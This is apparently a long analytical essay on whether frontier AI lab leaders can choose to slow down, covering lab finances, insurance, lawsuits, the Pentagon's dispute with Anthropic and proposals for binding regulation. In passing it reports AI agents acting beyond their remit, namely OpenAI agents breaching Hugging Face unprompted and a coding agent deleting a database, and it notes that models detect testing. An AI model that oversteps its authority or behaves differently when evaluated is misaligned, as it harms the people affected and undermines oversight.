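Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that these terms constrain anyone much more than the old ones did. He says Altman picked the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Even so, because the committee can veto a release, Altman can't say that OpenAI lacks the authority to stop one.

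### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and investors had no formal power to block the decision.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of a lab without the people who built its models. Altman was chief executive again five days after the board fired him, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

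The crisis showed that formal control gives little power if staff and money can go elsewhere. But the staff and investors overruled a board to restore a chief executive. They might not overrule a chief executive who chose to slow down, especially one they had just fought to keep. Their shares would give them a reason to object, but Amodei's six-week delay is too short to show whether staff and investors would do so.

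Staff can also leave because a lab is moving too fast. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic. He said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A leader who fears losing researchers therefore has reasons to avoid moving too fast as well as too slowly.

Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's old board with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever agreed to install when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli seller. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the seller permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors likewise defeated their own purpose, because Altman stayed and several safety-minded people left.

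Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors could dissolve the trust, which would discourage the trustees from pushing investors too far. The trust's designers described that power as a safeguard for stockholders in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and made the required majority grow over time. Fried and Reiter wrote before the founders' share became public. Even after that share lapses, investors will need 85% of all ordinary shares to take back the trust's board seats, The Business Times reported. Public shareholders are therefore a much weaker check than Fried and Reiter had in mind.

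### What company law permits

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic warns investors that it may therefore delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The status does less to restrain careless leaders than to protect careful ones, because under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty.

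Google and Meta are ordinary companies, but their leaders have much of the same freedom. American courts seldom second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and directors could defend a delay as a way to avoid lawsuits or protect the company's reputation. Company law is therefore a weak justification for hurrying at any of these labs.

### Anthropic's cash and its contracts

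At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but this included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. On these figures, Anthropic could easily afford a delay of several weeks.

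The reply is that Anthropic has already promised the money to its suppliers. The deals it named in its October prospectus come to between $782 billion and $807 billion, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. They are not equally binding, as sorting them by their exit terms shows:

| Terms | Suppliers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, unless the supplier fails to perform or a party defaults | Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | $430.6 billion |
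| Largely dependent on the supplier securing or delivering the capacity | Nscale, Lambda | Up to $85.9 billion |
| Open to cancellation on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceXAI, which runs xAI | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Estimated, with no fixed sum | Further Google chips, AMD | $145–170 billion |

Only a little over half of the total is firm. An earlier draft of the prospectus put the commitments at $518 billion, about 80% of them non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That made about $414 billion firm, with the same four suppliers. The total has since grown by more than $260 billion, while the firm commitments to those suppliers have grown by about $17 billion.

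In November, Anthropic raised its stated commitments to $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The total leaves out the estimated deals with Google and AMD, so it must include at least $250 billion beyond the contracts in the table. The part that is firm may well have grown too.

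Anthropic can cover the next year's $70 billion from the cash it held before the listing, but later years are harder to cover. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. If Anthropic cancelled the SpaceXAI deal, which accounts for about $37 billion of that, the other four would still cost about $66 billion a year. That is close to its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate and would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. Anthropic therefore has enough money to lose weeks or months, but not to go several years without growth.

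Even Anthropic's firm contracts don't force it to keep training at full speed. Tom's Hardware reports that the company runs its computing as a single pool, that customers want more than it can supply, and that serving them accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic pauses a training run, it may be able to sell some of the capacity to waiting customers. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at a high price to meet demand, and a pause might have reduced that bill. Shifting capacity to customers works only while demand exceeds supply, and customers may leave if the models fall behind.

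### Pressure from suppliers and shareholders

Some of Anthropic's financing penalises slow growth. It may issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at 9% interest. If it fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at a 15% discount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The extra interest on the full $42 billion would be about $1.7 billion a year, or nine days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A leader who believed a delay would prevent a disaster could pay that, though the discounted shares would also cost existing owners money.

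Amazon has no vote or board seat at Anthropic, but it releases up to $15 billion of financing as Anthropic reaches computing milestones, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also handle 48% of Anthropic's revenue through their cloud services while selling competing models. SpaceXAI can also cancel its contract, so Musk could take computing power away from a rival at 90 days' notice. Anthropic's suppliers may therefore limit its leaders' choices more than its shareholders do.

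Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes new capital more expensive and reduces the value of the shares that keep staff at the company. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion when it listed on 19 November, but was worth around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, Scripps News reported. The fall doesn't seem to have deterred Amodei, who announced the training delay 11 days after the listing. The shares rose about 7% that day, but index funds also had to buy the stock, so Tech Trenches doesn't say how much of the rise came from his announcement.

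Altman justified keeping OpenAI private by saying that listing it during a major change in what models can do might push it to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. Newcomer's *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* describes this as spin for a delay in uncertain markets. Whatever his motive, Altman was choosing how much pressure from public investors to accept. But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can also press for growth.

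### Whether belief in a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could start one. If one lab expects another to speed up, it speeds up first, which confirms the other's fears. When Anthropic tells investors that it must automate AI research or lose, its rivals read this too and may speed up in response.

Fernández Domingos and Han observed copying of unsafe play, which gives this weak support. But a belief can be self-fulfilling even if no single leader can end it, so this part of the argument gives leaders more choice as a group than individually. If Altman and Musk already expect a race, Amodei doesn't change their expectations by abandoning his own. He would have to make a sacrifice they could see, and even then they might use the time it gave them to catch up.

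### Which leaders have the most choice

Zuckerberg has the most freedom of the lab leaders. He owns about 14% of Meta but controls 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. Meta takes in $64.6 billion a quarter, mostly from a business that doesn't depend on selling the best model. The Business Times notes that he can revisit his AI spending, while contracts fix much of Anthropic's. Still, Meta's investment exceeded the cash from its operations in the third quarter. Competition may give him a reason to rush a model, but he could choose to wait.

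Musk has similar control over xAI, and SpaceX's other businesses could fund it during a delay. Pichai can draw on Google's advertising income, but he is an employee, so the choice is as much Page and Brin's as his.

Amodei has the cash to wait now, and he has used some of it, but his bills will grow from 2027 as suppliers deliver more capacity. His best chance to accept a long delay may therefore come before most of that capacity arrives.

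The case that lab leaders are in control is weakest for Altman. He has no controlling vote, his directors must put safety ahead of returns, and he needs new money from investors. Yet when the board used its legal power to fire him in 2023, staff and investors got him reinstated, so he may have more control than the documents give him.

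## The view that customers, insurers and courts reward safety

Caution may also be in a lab's financial interest. The arguments so far treat it as a disadvantage, and differ over whether a lab's leaders can accept it. But a bank that connects a model to its payment system wants one that won't send money to the wrong account. An insurer can charge a careless company more, and a company that hurts people can end up in court. If these pressures were strong enough, a leader who cared only about profit would still test a model properly, and it would matter much less who ran the labs.

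Anthropic's sales fit this view. The company has a reputation for caution, sells mainly to businesses, and is growing very fast. But many of its customers probably chose Claude for its programming ability, and their purchases don't show how much, if anything, they paid for safety.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its version of the argument a "race to the top". A careful lab adopts a safeguard and shows that it can still sell its models. Customers and job applicants then ask other labs why they don't do the same, and those labs adopt the safeguard too. The careful lab loses its advantage, which gives it a reason to look for the next safeguard. This is why Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

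The spread of safety policies roughly fits this view. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. But governments were also pressing for such documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, so customers may have had little to do with some of the copying.

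Labs also adopted these policies while they cost little. Anthropic's original promise to pause could have cost the company a great deal, and it weakened the promise in 2026. The market could have sustained the original promise only if customers paid Anthropic more for it than a pause might cost, and Anthropic evidently didn't expect them to.

### What buyers will pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a market would produce if one provider sold a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider is not liable and loses nothing directly.

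The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee, does further safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b reflects how expensive accidents are. A higher β means that training reduces accidents faster. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and makes the provider's general data less useful to a firm than data about its own business.

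Suppose five firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). By Tsoy's formulas, if safety training raises one firm's profit by $7 before the cost of the training, the other four lose $4 in total because the safer firm takes some of their customers. The industry gains only $3, but the firm counts all $7, so it buys more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit (about 1.5 times as much when β = 1).

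More competition doesn't necessarily make AI safer. If the market grows from two such firms to five, each firm sells less and gains less from preventing accidents, so the level of safety it would choose falls by about 17%. Having more firms as customers does give the provider a stronger reason to invest in safety, because one round of training helps them all. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the firms add no safety measures of their own.

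A safer model saves each firm money, and the provider profits from safety only by bargaining for a share of that saving through its fees. If the provider gets half and ρ is 0.5, it does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The figure falls to 18% if it charges by the token, the small unit of text labs usually use to bill software developers, because a fee that rises with use makes a firm less competitive, so the firm will agree to pay less.

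These shortfalls in the provider's safety investment arise when its customers also train the model, and those customers make up the difference themselves. The finished product is just as safe but costs more to build. The provider's underinvestment is more worrying when customers can't do the safety work. A travel agency, for example, can't test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Making the provider liable may also change little. If the law only moves part of the cost of an accident from the firm to the provider, the provider raises its fee and neither invests differently. Liability matters more when it covers harm that neither paid for before. Even then, it can reduce safety spending if training can't prevent most of the harm, because the extra cost shrinks the market.

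Tsoy considers smaller errors and leaves out catastrophes. The model also doesn't test the race to the top. In a version with several providers, each finds its customers before it invests in safety, so it can't win customers by being safer. Adding providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment.

### Who bears the harm

In Tsoy's market, the firm that buys the model pays for accidents the model causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, for which market forces add to the pressure of liability, from non-product accidents, for which they do much less. A stranger injured in a non-product accident must rely on the courts because, unlike a customer, they can't take their business elsewhere.

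The market rewards safety best in cases like a coding agent deleting a customer's database. The customer notices at once, knows which product did it, and can claim under its contract or switch to a rival. The market works less well if the agent leaves a security flaw that nobody finds for two years, and part of that harm falls on the people whose data the customer holds.

When an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, the attacker gets what he paid for, and the hospital may not be the lab's customer. To recover its losses from the lab, the hospital would have to find out which model the attacker used and then persuade a court that the lab should pay for someone else's crime. Identifying the model can be hard even when no criminal is trying to hide it. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI told it. Safeguards against such misuse can also lose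 a lab money, because they sometimes block legitimate security researchers.

Liability works worst when a catastrophe would cost more than the lab is worth. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, and its shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.3 billion. Spending $3 billion to remove the risk would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for the shareholders. If the accident killed everyone who might sue, the lab would pay no damages, although its shareholders would have other reasons to want to prevent it.

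### What lawsuits have changed

Some companies that were sued have changed their products before any verdict. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, and the company launched parental controls the following month. Character.AI, a chatbot company that isn't a frontier lab, faced several suits over harm to teenagers and stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with several of the families. These changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025.

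Those suits concerned harm to users. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. A judgment in that case could help settle whether a lab must pay when a user harms someone else.

Even a very large payment may not hurt a lab much. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. That was about 1% of the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026, and the company kept selling its models.

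### When insurance makes companies safer

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Trout writes that it can charge risky companies more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards, or fund safety research. But insured companies may take less care because the insurer will pay (moral hazard). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Sometimes they don't, since insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged superficial compliance. Trout expects insurance to help least with product accidents and small risks, because customers already punish companies for those.

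Bankruptcy weakens insurance for the same reason it weakens liability. In the $10 trillion example, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion. Most of that would insure other people against damage the company could never pay for, so the shareholders would buy less cover or none. An insurer can go bankrupt too, so it would cap its payout far below $10 trillion and would then have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

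Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. A company without cover has more of its own money at stake, which may make it more careful, but it also has no insurer checking on it.

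Trout concludes that governments would have to make insurance compulsory, but only for a few major developers and only for catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a rule, although it didn't fund the research. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Without competitors, the insurer wouldn't have to relax its standards to win customers. In a mutual, each lab would also have money at stake in the others' safety.

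The rule would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave no outsider bearing the risk. Trout also thinks insurance works best if victims don't have to prove carelessness or if the law makes one party solely liable. The insurer then has a clearer idea of what it is covering.

American nuclear power works partly this way. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators pay into a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, so the public still bears the risk of costs above that amount.

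Compulsory insurance would also depend on whether insurers could tell a safe lab from a dangerous one. Insurers would have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Inspections might help, but models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large customer may want fewer safeguards, especially when those safeguards protect other people. The US Defense Department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days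 to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, though the government could have simply ended the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says they also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic's computing power.

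OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. It lists the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Department policy already requires human control.

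Axios reported that critics worried the agreement left room for surveillance of Americans. On 2 March, OpenAI announced added wording against intentional domestic surveillance and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The company also told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

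OpenAI advertised its limits as stricter than Anthropic's, which gives the idea of a race to the top a little support. But the Department found another supplier within a day of Anthropic's refusal, on terms closer to those it wanted. The surge in downloads of Claude is weak evidence that consumers reward caution, because the app is free to download.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had made its two designations under different laws. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found the other designation unlawful.

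On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block authorised military work. OpenAI controls the safety filters on the models it supplies, so the same reasoning might apply if it had a dispute with the Department.

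The ruling lets the Department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for Department work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

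## The dispute over binding rules for every lab

If customers, insurers and courts don't reward caution enough, a government can require it of every lab. Some labs now ask for this. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model that fails its safety tests. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Opponents include President Trump, his former AI adviser David Sacks, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Their reasons differ, so a reply to one may not answer another.

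### How a shared minimum changes the choice

Suppose two evenly matched labs, A and B, each have a model ready for a last round of safety tests. If only one lab skips the tests, it launches first and takes customers from the other. If both skip, neither gains an advantage and both run a higher risk of a costly accident. The fine for skipping is $100 million, but the regulator catches only some offenders. The table gives A's expected profit in millions of dollars, and B's position is the same.

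| What the labs do | No rule | 15% chance of detection | 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A skips, B tests | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| A tests, B skips | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both skip | 40 | 25 | 15 |

With no rule, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both skip and earn 40, when both could have earned 60 by testing.

A lab that skips testing faces an expected fine equal to the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If that chance is 25%, the expected fine is $25 million, which exceeds the $20 million that A could gain by skipping, so both labs test. If it is 15%, the expected fine is $15 million, and A still gains by skipping if B tests, but not if B skips too. One lab may then test while the other skips, and the lab that tests earns $30 million, less than it would have earned with no rule. Careful labs therefore have a reason to want strong enforcement.

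Deterring a real lab would take a large fine. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If launching a week early were worth a tenth of that, and regulators caught one offender in four, a fine would have to exceed about $520 million to deter a lab that cared only about profit.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make the same argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want shared standards so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI itself lost ground by pausing in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked governments to require other labs to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had just agreed to do. Gan's model also supports a common rule, though on speed rather than testing.

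The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a reason for slow adoption that doesn't depend on a race. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they model industries that can adopt a productive but possibly disastrous technology, and may be unable to give it up after a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, so adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, a more promising technology calls for slower adoption. In the model, firms adopt too fast because they don't bear all the damage.

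Their model covers the industries that use AI, not the labs that build it. They also find that one rule for all industries helps but usually isn't enough. That finding supports limits on particular uses at least as much as it supports a rule for labs.

### Four kinds of rule

Disclosure rules require a lab to publish how it tests its models, what it finds and which serious incidents it has had. They affect a release only if someone reacts, for example if a customer leaves or a court punishes a false statement. A leader willing to admit to one week of testing can still release after a week.

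Under an audit rule, outsiders check the lab's conduct, which makes violations more likely to be detected. Amodei wants evaluators to have nearly the same access as employees, like supervisors in some banks, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. An audit alone leaves the decision with the lab, and an auditor may go easy on a lab that pays it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

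When a release needs official approval, much depends on what happens if the official does nothing. Under a licensing system the model stays unreleased, whereas under a power to block the lab can release it unless the agency steps in. Amodei proposes compulsory tests with a power to block. According to notes reproduced by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters in August 2026 that he was open to compulsory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot".

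A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei's June proposal dealt with deployment, but that by November he also wanted risk assessments before training and internal use, and a power to block both. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also apply inside the lab.

Liability lets the lab decide how much testing is enough and makes it pay for harm afterwards. Officials don't have to work that out in advance, but a catastrophe may cost more than the lab can pay.

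### The cost to small firms

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that audits are "fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot." As an indication of the possible scale, Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The same bill would be 40% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. A smaller company would need fewer evaluators, but its bill probably wouldn't shrink in proportion to its revenue.

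Andreessen made a similar complaint in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he said big companies were lobbying for protection from startups and, "even worse", from open-source developers, who let others use and modify their software.

Supporters reply that a law can exempt small firms. California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own June framework, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of training), is harder to judge. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that this threshold is about 1% of the computation used for today's frontier models and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

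Whether that matters depends on how the framework combines the computing threshold with a test of company size, and accounts differ on this. Quartz (2026) joins the two with "and", which would let a small firm train a large model and remain exempt. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* joins them with "or", which would cover any firm above the computing threshold.

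Exemptions also weaken the rule. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller expects the next breakthroughs to come from "smaller, unencumbered developers". If he is right, a law that exempts small firms may not cover the developer of the most dangerous model.

### Rules that suit the labs

A separate complaint is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. In October 2025, while still in office, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). By September 2026 he was also accusing the labs of trying to form a cartel. Townhall cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airline in 40 years.

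Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains that a costly rule puts a lab at a disadvantage if it follows the rule alone, but gives it an advantage once the state imposes the rule on rivals who find it harder to bear. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that even Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor who might profit from weaker competition, warns that such rules could create an oligopoly.

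Amodei's proposals fit this account only in part. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access, so a law requiring it would mostly add to other labs' costs. But a legal minimum waiting period of 60 days would slow Anthropic down too, because it currently waits 14. Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which "would cost Anthropic", but the proposal in his November essay would keep labs liable for carelessness.

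Sacks also disputes METR's independence. The American Conservative reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Amodei's proposals would allow a government agency to do the evaluations instead.

In an August post that The Code archived, Amodei replied that people who equate regulation with capture underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". He compared such processes to courts, which protect the weak better than mob justice does. The comparison assumes that the regulator is fair, which his critics doubt.

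Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the labs but doesn't share Sacks's dislike of rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he wants the industry regulated rather than left to police itself. Weaker rules would worsen the problem he describes by leaving more of the policing to the labs.

### What officials know and what they might do

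In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the former Microsoft executive argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. Amodei concedes that regulators "often lack the information needed to make the right decisions", and says this is why Anthropic supported only disclosure laws in 2025, when the risks were less clear. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure.

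Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Disclosure and embedded evaluators would give officials some of the information they lack.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries more about officials' motives. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who would hold the kill switch. Amodei's June essay briefly addresses this by limiting the power to block to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and asking for safeguards against political favouritism.

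The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes Le Pogam's worry more plausible. Anthropic waited about five months for a court to find one of the two supply chain labels unlawful. If an agency wrongly blocked a release for that long, the lab could lose its entire lead over its American rivals.

Andreessen also objected in 2024 that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". This objection would apply even to a well-informed and honest regulator. According to Fortune (2024), Amodei answered that the human brain is also "just math", and that calling something maths doesn't make it harmless.

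Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), offers a more practical alternative in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, which recommends regulating harmful uses of AI but not its development. That could work for fraud or stalking, where a person misuses a finished product. It is poorly suited to cases like the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents attacked during development and nobody had asked them to.

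### Developers outside the rule

In the two-lab example, a third lab in another country could skip the tests and take customers from both A and B. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November 2026.

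The damage depends on how long the rule delays a lab. A lab that lost the full 60 to 90 days on each of two models a year would fall back four to six months annually, so a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese labs would last one to three years. The real loss should be smaller, because researchers and older models could keep working during the wait. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips and seek an agreement with China. An agreement may be hard to reach, since Chinese state media called his September essay a "Cold War playbook".

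Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause a different problem. A law could require an American developer to test a model before publishing its weights, but it couldn't recall the copies afterwards. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast from his own firm, Horowitz defends open models as critical for security, innovation and competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic didn't sign, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes Amodei saying he has "never advocated" a ban. Quartz (2026) reported that he admits a ban would protect American labs from competition.

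### Predictions to check

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want an AI bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to have little enthusiasm for it.

If supporters are right, a binding rule will lengthen testing most at the labs that now test least, and labs will stop citing rivals as a reason to relax safeguards. If testing times stay the same, either the rule requires too little or the labs don't expect anyone to enforce it.

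If the entry-cost objection is right, fewer new developers will reach the frontier after a rule takes effect, and some firms will keep their models or revenue just below the threshold. A fall in new entrants would be weak evidence by itself, because the rising price of computing power also keeps firms out. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to compare firms just above and just below the threshold.

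If critics are right to suspect regulatory capture, we would expect Anthropic and OpenAI to support the duties they already meet and lobby against costly ones, such as a 60-day wait or wider liability. We would also expect the agency to treat newcomers more harshly than established labs.

Sinofsky's argument implies that officials will hold back harmless models and approve some that later cause serious incidents. The approvals will be easier to judge than the refusals, because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done. If Trump and Sacks are right about China, Chinese labs will close the gap faster after the rule takes effect than before.

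## What a delayed release costs a lab

The case for a common rule is strongest if a lab loses a lot by waiting when its rivals don't. If a lab could wait six weeks and lose almost nothing, its leaders would have little excuse for short testing and little need for a law that also slowed their rivals. The loss depends on how many customers leave during the delay, how many come back, and how far rivals advance. Economists have modelled the choice of whether to wait, and their models can be compared with some evidence from 2026, when several labs delayed training or releases.

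### Releasing first or learning from a rival

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or wait one period. Each product has the same chance of being unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns a profit in each period if its product is safe and pays damages if it isn't. Firms that release together split the market equally, so each gets half the profit or pays half the damages. Once a product is out, everyone learns whether it is safe, and its maker can withdraw an unsafe one without further harm. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but the test may miss a danger.

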